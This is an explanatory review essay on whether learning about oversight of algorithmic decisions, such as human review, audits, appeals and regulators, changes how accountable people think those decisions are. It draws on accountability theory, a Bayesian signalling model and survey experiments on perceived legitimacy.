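# Does knowing about oversight change how accountable people think automated decisions are?

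## What oversight, public awareness and perceived accountability mean

Perceived accountability is how far people believe that decision-makers have to answer for a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and act on that judgement. The idea comes from the study of government and now matters for automated decisions. These are decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a benefit or a loan, that an algorithm makes or largely determines, whether or not a human signs them off. Agencies and companies that use such algorithms often announce some form of oversight, in which people or institutions check, correct or sanction the system and those who run it. Researchers have tested whether people who learn of this oversight see the decisions and those behind them as more accountable. Few measured accountability itself, and most instead measured trust, fairness or legitimacy, which are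 easy to confuse with accountability and do not always change with it.

Suppose a woman applies for housing support. An algorithm compares her application with tax records, puts her income above the limit and recommends a refusal, which an official confirms. In the refusal letter, the agency tells her that an official has reviewed the result. She may then think the agency is more accountable for the decision. She may also skip that line, or read it and assume it is standard wording. The research examines which of these reactions people have and how common each one is.

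### What accountability requires

Researchers who study algorithms often borrow their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written with the European Union in mind, he defines it as a relation between an actor (the account giver) and a forum (the account holder). The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* groups these elements into three phases (information, justification and possible consequences) and treats the definition as directly applicable to algorithmic decisions.

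In the housing claim, the actor is hard to identify because the official who confirmed the result, the agency that employs her and the firm that built the algorithm could each owe the explanation. Bovens counts courts, ombudsmen, audit offices, parliaments and journalists as possible forums. The claimant could also be the forum if she can do more than receive a letter. The duty to explain may be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but an agency free to give whatever account it likes is not accountable in this sense. The agency has to explain its conduct in this case, including why it used that income figure and what the official looked at before she confirmed the result. Questioning means that someone can press the agency on those points, and judgement means that someone can find the refusal wrong. Consequences range from a fine or a reversed decision to bad publicity.

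Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens thinks it should, because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes giving an account from merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" to avoid excluding ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress.

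By this standard, the sentence in the claimant's letter offers very little accountability. She learns of a check inside the agency, but not of any forum or any way to ask questions. If the agency had added the address of an appeal tribunal, she would have learned of a forum where the decision could be questioned and judged, with a possible consequence. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because publishing information does not guarantee that any forum will examine it. He also excludes consultation before a policy starts, since accountability concerns what an actor has already done.

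All of this describes actual accountability, which is a fact about institutions. Perceived accountability is a belief about that fact, and it can be too low or too high. People may underestimate accountability if their country has an active ombudsman they have never heard of. When human reviewers are involved, people are more likely to overestimate it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files, some with an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the general point that a person can remain formally responsible for a decision while the system shapes the judgement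 behind it. If the official in the housing case confirmed the refusal in ten seconds, a claimant who feels reassured by the review has been misled and does not benefit from perceiving more accountability.

### Trust, legitimacy, fairness and blame

Trust is an expectation that someone or something will perform well. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), for example, asked participants to rate from 0 to 6 how much they trusted an algorithm to make good-quality recommendations. The housing claimant could give a high rating because the agency has always got her payments right, while believing that nobody would answer for a mistake. If she then reads that a court has fined the agency twice, she has good evidence that it is accountable, but she probably trusts it less.

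The distinction matters because trust dominates the literature. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 items published between 2011 and 2025 and found that the word "trust" appears more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers focus on it. They also criticize researchers for using "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably.

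Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision or an authority is proper and deserves acceptance, even from those who lose by it. The claimant may accept the income limit because an elected parliament set it, without thinking that the agency must explain anything to her. She may also watch a committee she considers partisan interrogate the agency's director, and come away thinking the agency is more accountable but no more legitimate. Some experiments test how accountability affects perceived legitimacy. Brummel and de Blok (2024), in *Do political and social accountability arrangements increase citizens' legitimacy perceptions*, presented invented cases to a representative sample of 1,574 people in the Netherlands and found that accountability to citizens raised perceived legitimacy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, also measured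 legitimacy, but varied who gives and who receives the account. Because both studies varied accountability and measured legitimacy, their results do not establish how accountable participants thought the agency was.

Procedural fairness, which concerns how an authority reaches a decision, is harder to separate from perceived accountability. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 empirical studies and distinguished procedural fairness from distributive fairness (who gets what), informational fairness (whether people receive explanations) and interpersonal fairness (which for algorithms they tie to privacy and to leaving protected data alone). A claimant who knows that the same rules apply to everyone may call the procedure fair and still see no one who answers for it. News that a regulator can fine the agency afterwards may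 raise perceived accountability without changing her view that the algorithm should never have used her bank data. But one standard criterion of a fair procedure is that someone can revoke the decision, and an appeal offers that. When people rate a process as fairer after learning of an appeal, part of the rise may therefore be a belief about accountability. Some computer scientists define procedural fairness much more narrowly, in terms of which input features the algorithm uses, so two studies of procedural fairness may measure very different things.

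Blame is a judgement that someone did wrong, and it usually needs a harm. People can also blame things that cannot answer for what they do, such as an algorithm. In 2020, when the pandemic closed exam halls, England's exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set A-level grades. *The algorithm will screw you*, an analysis of the reaction on Twitter, reports that people blamed the government, Ofqual and the algorithm, and that the algorithm was most often presented as the active agent. People can feel this kind of anger without believing that an account giver exists, and they can think an agency fully answerable for a decision that went well while blaming nobody. Blame also depends on its target. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who themselves took decisions as overseers rated the moral responsibility of the overseer, the system and the developer separately, on seven-point scales.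 Changing which actions they could take shifted the ratings for the overseer far more clearly than those for the system.

### Forms of oversight

The arrangements that agencies and companies announce fall under eight headings.

- **Notice:** the organisation tells people that an algorithm is involved, and sometimes who oversees it. A notice checks nothing, but few people could use the other safeguards without one.
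- **Human in the loop:** a person reviews, approves or can override each output before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* separates this from a human "on the loop", who monitors and steps in for exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance, and so sees harm to individuals late.
- **Appeal:** the person affected asks someone to look at the decision again and change it.
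- **Impact assessment:** the organisation sets out, ideally before launch, whom the system could harm and how. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) warns of a widening gap between the impacts that assessors measure and the harms that people suffer.
- **Audit:** someone tests the system or its records against a standard.
- **Certificate:** a body vouches that the system meets a standard, and the public sees only the label.
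- **Public register:** a government publishes a list of the algorithms it uses.
- **Regulator:** a public authority can investigate, order changes and often impose fines.

These forms of oversight differ a great deal by Bovens's test. A register supplies information and leaves it to others to act as a forum. The human reviewer usually belongs to the organisation that has to answer, so she is part of the actor. A regulator with real powers comes close to supplying the whole relation between actor and forum. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning. Laws and policies use the term both for a self-assessment and for a rigorous review by independent outsiders with access to the data. The AI Now Institute (2023) found that governments implement their algorithmic accountability policies in widely varying ways. Participants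 in an experiment who read that a system "has passed an audit" have to assume a particular kind of audit, and most will not know that there are different kinds.

### From an arrangement to a changed judgement

The review in the housing case can change what the claimant thinks of the agency only if five things happen in order. The review has to exist, the agency has to make it public, and the claimant has to notice it, believe what she reads, and judge the agency differently as a result. Disclosure is only the second step. Awareness, meaning what people have noticed and believe, may not follow.

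Social media research suggests that explaining an automated system to people is only loosely connected to what they understand about it. Platforms attach small labels to posts to explain why a user sees them, yet, according to *Behind the Feed* (2026), users form "folk theories" of how the ranking works from limited signals in the interface and their own experience. In *Exploring social media users’ experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 515 US adults about which labels they find in their own feeds.

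Explanations can also improve people's understanding of a system more than they affect their judgement of it. Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, gave participants different explanations of Facebook's News Feed. All of them made people more aware of how the system works, but were less helpful for judging whether its output was right. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, describe an earlier experiment on five styles of explanation. Understanding generally improved, but fairness ratings depended more on whether the outcome was favourable.

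Suppose, to use invented figures, that the sentence about the review raises perceived accountability by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale among people who read and believe it, and has no effect on anyone else. In an experiment where everybody reads it and half believe it, the average rises by 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 points. If only a third of real claimants read that far in the letter, and half of those believe it, the average rises by 0.6 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.1 points. Most of the published evidence is of the first kind, measuring the effect when everybody reads the sentence rather than the effect across everyone who is sent the letter.

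An online experiment shows people the text, so it can test the last two steps, belief and judgement. It reveals little about whether people would notice the text in ordinary life, which requires a field study or a survey of people who have received real decisions. An agency could test noticing, belief and judgement together in a field experiment by sending people one of two versions of its letter at random. Only an examination of the agency can establish whether the official's review exists in any meaningful sense.

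### How the studies work

The most common experiment in this field is the vignette experiment, in which people judge short invented cases whose details the researcher varies at random. Half of the participants might read the housing letter with the sentence about the review and half without it. Because the researcher assigns the versions at random, the two groups should be similar on average in income, politics and prior trust in government. The estimated effect of the sentence is the first group's mean answer minus the second group's, with a margin of error for chance differences between the groups.

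A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. For example, participants might compare two benefit systems that differ in accuracy, cost, whether an official reviews the results and whether outsiders audit them, then choose one or rate both. From many such comparisons, researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choices or ratings on average, across all combinations of the others. This lets them compare forms of oversight directly. However, each form is described in only a few words in a table, and participants notice features they might miss in a real letter.

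In either design, the result depends heavily on what the comparison group reads. Suppose one group reads that an official reviewed the algorithm's result. If the comparison group reads only that an algorithm refused the claim, many of them may assume that an official was involved anyway, and the difference will look small. Telling them outright that no human saw the case would probably widen the difference, partly because that news is alarming in itself. If they read nothing about an algorithm, only the first group learns both that an algorithm decides and that an official checks it, and these two facts may have opposite effects on perceived accountability.

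*Shall AI moderators be made visible* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few studies of perceived accountability itself. Participants spent two days on a simulated social network, where they saw comments moderated by an automated system, by other users, or by an unidentified source. Participants in the last condition knew that moderation had happened but had to guess who was behind it, so the study is about the effect of naming the moderator. Its realistic feed gives a better idea of what people notice than a paragraph on a survey page does.

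Experiments remain a minority of the research. Of the items that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments. Surveys can establish what people know and which beliefs are correlated, but they cannot by themselves show that one belief causes another, even when researchers fit structural equation models, in which they specify the presumed influences among the measured variables. The samples are also geographically narrow. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues collected up to March 2021, 23 took place in the United States.

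### Measuring perceived accountability

Typical questionnaire items for fairness and trust are easy to find. In *Laypeople's Attitudes*, participants rated how fair it was for job candidates that an algorithm made recommendations, on a scale from "not fair at all" to "very fair". Trust questionnaires date back at least to one by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, and *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tests the validity of questionnaires about trust in AI.

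Perceived accountability has no comparable standard. Items based on Bovens would measure how far people agree with statements such as these, written for illustration: "The agency would have to explain this decision if I asked"; "Someone outside the agency can question how it decided"; "If the decision is wrong, the agency will face consequences." Reading about the official's review might slightly increase the claimant's agreement with the first statement but not with the other two. A single item on whether the decision is "accountable" would not show this difference.

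The validated scales measure related concepts. Borden and Zhang (2024), in *Towards a Conceptualization of Corporate Accountability*, built a scale for how consumers view companies in general. It has three factors, or groups of items that people tend to answer alike: voluntary transparency, responsiveness to consumers' demands, and consumers' belief that they can sanction the company. The third factor closely matches what Bovens means by consequences. The second is closer to responsiveness, which he deliberately separates from accountability. In *Unveiling the spirit of publicness*, perceived accountability and perceived transparency were separate factors, which offers some support for separating transparency from accountability too, though the respondents judged organisations from the inside.

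Other instruments measure the views of the person being held accountable. *A validated measurement for felt relational accountability* (2021), tested on two samples of Dutch public employees, measures how far officials see the person or body they answer to as legitimate and expert. In *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers*, "perceived accountability" means a teacher's own expectation of having to justify a judgement. This use of the phrase is legitimate, but it doesn't cover what parents or pupils believe.

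Studies of the public's view of algorithms have weaker tools. A much-discussed checklist by the communication researcher Shin has 27 measures covering accountability and six other criteria, but according to *Automatic transparency evaluation for open knowledge extraction systems*, it is not publicly available. In *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, a survey study, the accountability items combine opinions about whether regulation is adequate with worries that accountability is lacking. The researchers justify this by noting that all the items load on a single factor at 0.85 to 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. High loadings show only that people answer the items alike, so the items may not measure a belief that someone must answer for the system. A respondent who worries a great deal about missing accountability presumably believes the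 opposite.

The word "accountability" is hard to use in a questionnaire. Bovens remarks that it conveys an image of trustworthiness and fairness, so respondents who like an agency may call it accountable as a compliment. He adds that French, Portuguese, Spanish, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent and do not distinguish accountability from responsibility. People surveyed in one of those languages may therefore end up saying who is responsible for the refused housing claim, and they could correctly name the official even if nobody can make her explain the refusal.

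## Why knowing about oversight might raise, lower or not change perceived accountability

Theories disagree about whether the housing claimant should think the agency more answerable, less answerable or just as answerable once she reads that an official reviewed the refusal of her claim. Most of these theories are about trust, legitimacy or actual accountability, so using them to predict perceived accountability requires an extra assumption, which is often the weakest part of the argument.

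### Fair procedures

Procedural justice theory, which the psychologist Tom Tyler developed through research on police and courts, holds that people judge an authority by how it treats them and how it reaches decisions, as well as by what it decides. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, list four things people look for: voice (a chance to put their case), neutrality, respect, and officials whose motives they can trust. People who find these tend to see the authority as legitimate. In a 2009 lecture, *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, Tyler treats legitimacy as a felt obligation to defer to an authority voluntarily, even when there is little risk of punishment. In his research, legitimacy and moral agreement with the law were both better predictors of whether people obeyed it than their estimates of the risk of getting caught.

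An automated refusal does poorly on several of these points because nobody listened to the claimant and she met no official who could have shown her respect. Oversight can supply some of what is missing. An appeal gives her a voice, an audit for bias gives her reason to believe the agency is neutral, and a reviewing official might care about her case. The theory therefore predicts that learning about oversight will raise perceived legitimacy.

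For perceived accountability to rise too, the claimant has to see an appeal or respectful treatment as a way of making the agency answer to someone. An appeal is easier to see this way, because the appeal body is a forum in Bovens's sense, while an agency can treat people respectfully without answering to anyone.

The theory also suggests which forms of oversight should matter most. *How do the courts create popular legitimacy* reports that the legitimacy of courts depends most on whether people think judges are trustworthy and care about the public, and less on voice and neutrality. If people think about algorithms in the same way, a human reviewer should increase an agency's legitimacy more than a technical audit would, even where the audit is the better check. They may well not, because people have a much clearer idea of a judge than of an unnamed official who approves a computer's output.

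In-Mind's article *Human oversight of AI* gives several reasons why a human reviewer might reassure people. People may expect the reviewer to catch errors, consider individual circumstances, explain the result or be open to persuasion. They may also think that someone will have to answer if things go wrong, which is what perceived accountability means. In the article's example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic system, "DocBot", but only one has doctors review its treatment plans. Patients may prefer that hospital even if the doctors cannot explain DocBot's results and have no authority to change them. These reasons all depend on what patients believe about the doctor, so a token review could raise perceived accountability as much as a real one. This is a serious problem because human reviewers often miss errors.

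### The sanction of authority

Tyler's theory suits people who know they are dealing with an authority. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) starts instead with people who are subject to AI systems that they did not choose, cannot assess and often do not know they have encountered.

Many models of trust in AI assume a user who judges whether a particular system is capable and well-intentioned, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Knowles and Richards argue that ordinary people cannot do this because they lack the expertise, there are too many systems, and they usually have no way to opt out. People can still form an opinion of AI as a whole, which the paper calls "AI-as-an-institution". The term covers the rules organisations must follow and the resources for enforcing them, but not the companies themselves. On this view, people need "the sanction of authority",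 an assurance from expert auditors who can examine systems and enforce their findings, and do not need to trust any particular algorithm.

The argument draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who analysed institutions in terms of norms, power and symbols. All three have to work visibly. Norms lose their force if nobody punishes organisations that break them. Regulators need enough power to act, and people need to see that they have it. A symbol such as a certificate becomes worthless if everyone interprets it differently.

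Knowles and Richards's argument predicts that trust should grow when organisations point to external audits, or publicly admit that they found a harmful system and withdrew it. Trust should shrink when organisations certify themselves or hide their failures. Knowles and Richards think that explaining to the public how an algorithm works would also reduce trust, because it implies that people have to check the system themselves when an institution should do it for them. They still want people to be able to challenge AI systems, and they see lawsuits as a useful way to build up precedents.

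By this reasoning, the housing agency should say less about its own official's review and instead write that an outside inspectorate examined the algorithm and forced the agency to withdraw an earlier version.

In the paper's argument, people first come to believe that someone can examine AI systems and impose consequences, which is perceived accountability, and then they trust AI. A study that measures only trust therefore tests at once whether knowing about oversight raises perceived accountability and whether perceived accountability raises trust. If trust does not change, participants may have doubted that the regulator had any power, or believed it did and distrusted the algorithm anyway.

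Knowles and Richards offer a theoretical argument and no data. One difficulty with it is that people who don't notice the algorithms that affect them may not notice the regulators either. Knowles and Richards reply that the public forms impressions from the conduct of people who represent the institution, including companies, legislators and regulators. That conduct can also leave a bad impression, and they cite the US congressional hearings with Facebook, where legislators showed so little technical knowledge that they gave the public reason to doubt they could write good laws or punish companies.

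Tamò‐Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating for trust*, identify 16 factors that affect trust in AI and automation and ask how far regulation can influence each. They think law is more likely to affect trust by controlling which tasks AI may perform than by trying to make people aware of their own complacency or their bias towards automated advice. A ban on automated refusals might thus make the claimant trust the agency more without changing her view of whether it is accountable to anyone.

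### Distrust as a reason to trust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also focuses on institutions, but is more suspicious of the overseers. He draws on what the sociologist Piotr Sztompka called the paradox of democracy. Elections, fixed terms of office and independent courts all assume that people in power may abuse it, and these protections allow citizens to risk trusting their government.

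Laux applies this to the people who oversee AI, who may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes six principles:

- Organisations should justify their use of AI and show that the oversight works.
- Auditors should rotate, so that they do not come to depend on the companies they audit.
- Groups should make some decisions, since one person is easier to corrupt than several.
- No oversight body should have unlimited powers.
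- People should be able to appeal or go to court.
- The public should be able to see how the oversight operates and whether the human involvement is real.

These principles can conflict. An auditor who rotates often, for example, has less time to become good at the job.

If Laux is right, the claimant should see more accountability when she learns that someone also checks the official who reviewed her case, provided she reads that extra check as a form of insurance. She could also read it as an admission that the agency doesn't trust its own staff, and the theory doesn't establish which reading is more common. Laux accepts that good institutions may not produce trust, which "cannot be created on command", and writes that the most promising option is to signal trustworthiness. He also notes that Sztompka was describing the culture of a whole society rather than the psychology of individuals.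 An online experiment in which people read one paragraph about an auditor is therefore a poor test of the idea.

### Seeing a system and holding it to account

The arguments so far assume that people who see oversight have some reason to believe in it. Researchers who study transparency have long doubted that visibility brings accountability. The political scientist Jonathan Fox (2007) pointed out in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* that exposure works through shame, which has little effect on the shameless. He called transparency "opaque" when the published information doesn't show how an institution behaves, and "clear" when it does. He also distinguished "soft" accountability, where an institution has to answer questions, from "hard" accountability, where it can also face sanctions. Clear transparency may be enough for soft accountability, but hard accountability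 also needs someone with the power to punish.

The sentence in the housing letter is opaque in Fox's terms. The claimant learns that a review took place, but not how long it lasted or how often such reviews change the result. In *Does more transparency improve accountability?*, an evidence review from the U4 Anti-Corruption Helpdesk, Zúñiga (2018) likewise concludes that the link between transparency and accountability is not straightforward. Transparency is sometimes a precondition of accountability, and much depends on whether people design the two to support each other.

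Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) extended these doubts to algorithms. In *Seeing without knowing*, they set out ten limitations of transparency and criticised the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. Knowles and Richards quote a similar point from Maranke Wieringa, who reviewed research on algorithmic accountability. Wieringa argues that even if people could see all of an algorithm, they would not learn from it who chose its specifications or why it was judged good enough to use.

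These arguments concern actual accountability. They give reason to expect no change in perceived accountability only if the public shares the researchers' scepticism. If people equate seeing with governing, as the critics say, they would think an agency more accountable as soon as it published something, whether or not anyone could use the information. Perceived accountability would then rise without justification.

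A simpler reason to expect no change is that people rarely reconsider institutions they are used to. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, call this "embeddedness". The more an institution becomes part of daily life, the less willing people are to reassess its legitimacy. A claimant who has dealt with the housing agency for ten years may have a settled opinion of it that one sentence about oversight won't change. Embeddedness can also protect institutions that deserve less confidence than they get, and Stone and Mittelstadt suspect that automated systems benefit from this because so many essential services now use them.

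### Rules shaped by the regulated

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on American employment law gives a further reason for doubt. Anti-discrimination statutes were vague about what employers had to do. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, some of which changed little in practice. Courts increasingly accepted the existence of these structures as evidence that an employer was complying with the law, so employers had in effect helped to define the rules they had to follow.

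Something similar could happen with AI. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, may shift regulatory power to private actors through its use of technical standards and conformity assessments (checks that a system meets the requirements). Laux, discussing drafts of the Act, worried that AI developers could often choose their own auditors. In a market with a few powerful companies, an auditor who wants to be hired again may be lenient with the client.

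News of such oversight should leave perceived accountability unchanged only among people who know how the rules came about. The judges Edelman studied had legal training and heard evidence from both sides, yet they still often treated the structures as proof of compliance. A claimant who reads one line about oversight in a letter is probably no harder to convince.

### What an announcement is worth

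Whether the claimant should believe the announcement depends on how many organisations that answer to nobody make the same one. Economists call an observable action that may reveal a hidden quality a signal. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives the value of the signal here:

P(answerable, given an announcement) = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × u)

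p is the claimant's prior belief that the organisation is answerable, a is the share of answerable organisations that announce oversight, and u is the share of unanswerable ones that do. If p is 40% and a is 90%, then out of 100 organisations, 40 are answerable and 36 of those announce oversight.

If 60% of the other 60 organisations also announce oversight, they add another 36 announcements. Half of all announcements then come from answerable organisations, so her belief should rise from 0.4 to 0.5. If 90% of the others announce oversight, they add 54, and her belief should stay at 0.4 (36/90). If only 10% do, they add 6, and her belief should rise to about 0.86 (36/42).

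| Unanswerable organisations that announce oversight | Belief after an announcement | Belief after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The announcement has the same wording in all three rows, but it is informative only when unanswerable organisations find it hard to fake. The right-hand column shows why announcements that are easy to fake tend to lose their value. When 60% of unanswerable organisations announce oversight, belief that a silent organisation is answerable drops to 0.14. This gives silent organisations a good reason to start making announcements too. As more of them do so, the results approach those in the bottom row, where an announcement does not change belief.

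Any agency can say it takes oversight seriously, but it is harder to fake the name and address of an outside tribunal, a published count of the decisions the tribunal reversed, or a fine the agency had to pay. Knowles and Richards recommend much of this for other reasons.

If the law requires every agency to print the same notice of oversight, and every agency does, both shares are 100% and the notice is no evidence about this agency in particular. The law might still raise the claimant's prior belief above 0.4 if she thinks someone enforces it.

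The shares in the formula are the claimant's own estimates. Suppose she thinks that organisations advertise oversight mainly when they have something to hide, so that 50% of answerable organisations advertise it and 90% of the others do. Her belief should then fall to 0.27. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of the research, raises the similar possibility that people trust a company less if they think it is only pretending to follow ethical guidelines.

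### Why perceived accountability might fall

Perceived accountability might fall because people are cynical about oversight, or because a notice of oversight can remind them of risk. For example, an agency that announces an audit for racial bias tells its claimants that such bias is possible. According to Knowles and Richards, fiction, marketing and news coverage have already given the public a fearful picture of AI, so such a reminder would confirm what many people suspect.

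Such a reminder should directly lower trust, because the claimant now thinks an error is more likely. It lowers perceived accountability only if she then wonders, perhaps for the first time, who would answer for the error and cannot find out. This suggests that a vague notice is more likely to lower perceived accountability than a specific one, since both make her wonder who would answer but only the specific one names someone.

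People may also lose confidence when a safeguard raises their expectations and then visibly fails. Under Bayes's rule, however, they should not end up less confident than people who never heard of the safeguard, unless we add a further assumption. Suppose a credible announcement has raised a claimant's belief that an agency is answerable to 0.86. She then learns that it ignored a serious complaint, which she thinks happens at 10% of answerable organisations and 80% of the others. Her belief should fall to about 0.43. The same news should lower the belief of someone who never saw the announcement from 0.4 to about 0.08. The claimant's belief falls further but remains higher.

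A claimant who was told about a review should end up seeing the decision as less accountable than a claimant who was told nothing only if the failure discredits the announcement itself. She might discover, for example, that the official never opened her file. She would then know that the review was a sham and that the agency had misled her, which it had not done to the other claimant. Anger at a broken promise could have the same effect, even where the evidence alone would not justify it. Theories of disappointment therefore apply better to empty safeguards than to real ones that sometimes miss an error. Failures of certified systems partly test this, as do cases in which people blame the human reviewer for the system's fault.

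### The double message

The effect of an oversight notice depends on what its readers already believed, so researchers could not predict it solely from how people respond to oversight. Such a notice often discloses both that an algorithm is making decisions about the reader and that someone is checking it. Knowles and Richards observe that people often encounter AI without realising it. Many claimants may first learn that there was an automated result from the sentence about the official who "reviewed the automated result".

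Suppose, again with invented figures, that learning about the algorithm lowers perceived accountability by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and that learning about the review raises it by 0.3. A claimant who already knew about the algorithm goes up by 0.3 when she reads the notice. One who did not know goes down by 0.2. If k is the share of readers who already knew, the average effect of the notice is:

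0.3 − 0.5 × (1 − k)

The average effect of the notice is zero when 40% of readers already knew about the algorithm, negative when fewer did, and positive when more did. If 20% knew, the notice lowers perceived accountability by 0.1 points, and if 80% knew, it raises it by 0.2. The same notice could therefore lower perceived accountability one year and raise it a few years later because more people have learned that the agency uses an algorithm, even if nobody feels differently about human review.

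An experimenter sets k by choosing what the comparison group reads. If that text mentions the algorithm, k is effectively 100%. If it doesn't, the measured effect combines learning that an algorithm is used with learning that it is overseen, as happens when an agency first sends out such a letter. Two careful studies that use different comparison texts could therefore find effects in opposite directions and both be right.

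Some people may be reassured to learn that an algorithm makes the decision. Stone and Mittelstadt note that automated systems give an illusion of objectivity, and a claimant who thinks local officials are prejudiced may be relieved to hear that a computer compared the figures. She may be more worried to learn that an official can override the result. A notice may also reveal that an outside company is involved. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in American courts, which gave its developer, Northpointe, an influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state. A defendant who learns that someone has audited COMPAS may be learning for the first time that a private company played a part in the decision, and may reasonably wonder who that company answers to.

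## Experiments that compare several forms of oversight

Most experiments on oversight test one safeguard at a time. If an appeal helps in one study and an audit does nothing in another, the difference may come from the safeguards, the participants, the type of decision or the question asked. A few experiments avoid this problem by showing the same people several safeguards. They measured legitimacy, trust or which system people would choose, not perceived accountability, so they are more useful for ranking safeguards than for showing whether people think anyone has to answer for a decision.

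### Decisions by companies

*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys about decisions that companies make with algorithms. Each survey had 384 to 538 participants, all US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The surveys were run in 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released.

Participants read 20 to 30 short cases in about ten minutes. After each case they moved a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate", and the researchers scored the answers from -100 to +100. The answers are first impressions, because participants spent only 20 to 30 seconds on each case.

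In eight of the surveys a computer program made the decision. It chose which adverts someone sees, which songs go into a playlist, whether a platform takes down a video, whom a company hires or which insurance claims an insurer pays. (The remaining survey had people make the decisions.) Some surveys added the outcome, good or bad. Some added what the program had partly relied on, which could be the person's online activity, their race and ethnicity, or the day of the week. Four surveys added a safeguard, by saying that the person affected "is told" one of these things:

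- **Notice:** the organisation notifies people that a computer program made the decision.
- **Impact assessment:** the organisation did an impact assessment on the system.
- **Human overseer:** the organisation hired a professional to oversee the automated decision.
- **Audit:** an external firm checks every year that the decisions are not biased.
- **Appeal:** people can appeal against automated decisions to a review board.

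Of these forms of oversight, only the appeal lets the person take action. The review board is also the only clear case of a forum in Bovens's sense, although it is unclear from the text whether its members work for the company.

Martin and Waldman's regression table compares each safeguard with notice. A coefficient of -6.5 for the human overseer therefore means that participants rated those cases 6.5 points lower than cases with a notice. It does not mean that they rated them lower than cases that mention no safeguard. The first four rows of the table below give these coefficients, with an asterisk marking differences from notice that are statistically significant at the 5% level. The last two rows give average ratings, which allow a rough comparison with cases that mention no safeguard.

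| | Decision only | Outcome added | Race or day added | Both added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal | +4.5* | +8.3* | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Audit | -3.0* | +3.0* | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Human overseer | -6.5* | -0.4 | -2.8 | +0.3 |
| Impact assessment | -6.6* | -4.6* | -1.8 | -2.0 |
| Average rating, surveys with safeguards | 18.6 | 19.3 | -11.4 | -9.8 |
| Average rating, surveys without safeguards | 25.5 | 14.1 | -14.1 | -20.7 |

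Martin and Waldman predicted that any safeguard would help and that stronger ones would help more. When they varied only the decision and the safeguard, the appeal did better than notice, but the audit, the overseer and the impact assessment all did worse, which surprised them. The safeguards' effects were small for a 200-point scale. In the survey that combined outcomes with safeguards, a bad outcome lowered ratings by 27 points, more than three times the amount the appeal added.

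When decisions could take race or the day of the week into account, no safeguard differed reliably from notice. Ratings were about 40 points lower when decisions used race than when they used online activity. A good outcome did not make up for the use of race. Without any safeguard, decisions with good outcomes averaged 33.2, but those that relied on race averaged -34.2 even when the person got what they wanted.

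Participants judged human decision-makers about as harshly as they judged a computer program. In the survey that varied outcomes, race and the day of the week, the average was -17.1 when people made the decisions, compared with -20.7 in the matching survey about a program. Much of what participants objected to was therefore the decision itself, which no overseer or audit in these cases had changed.

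### Safeguards compared with silence

The last two rows of the table suggest that mentioning a safeguard can lower legitimacy. When the cases gave only the decision, legitimacy averaged 25.5 without safeguards and 18.6 with them. If each of the five safeguards appeared in about a fifth of the cases, the average was about 20.9 for notice, 25.4 for the appeal and 14.4 for the human overseer. On that estimate, the appeal, which was the best safeguard in the study, did no better than mentioning no safeguard, and the overseer did 11 points worse.

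In the other three pairs of surveys, the average was higher with safeguards, by 5.1 points when the cases included outcomes, 2.7 when they included race or the day of the week, and 10.8 when they included both. This pattern is consistent with a safeguard both reminding people of a risk and reassuring them about it. If so, mentioning a yearly check for bias would raise a new worry for someone who has read only that a program picks songs, but would simply reassure someone who already knows that the program used race.

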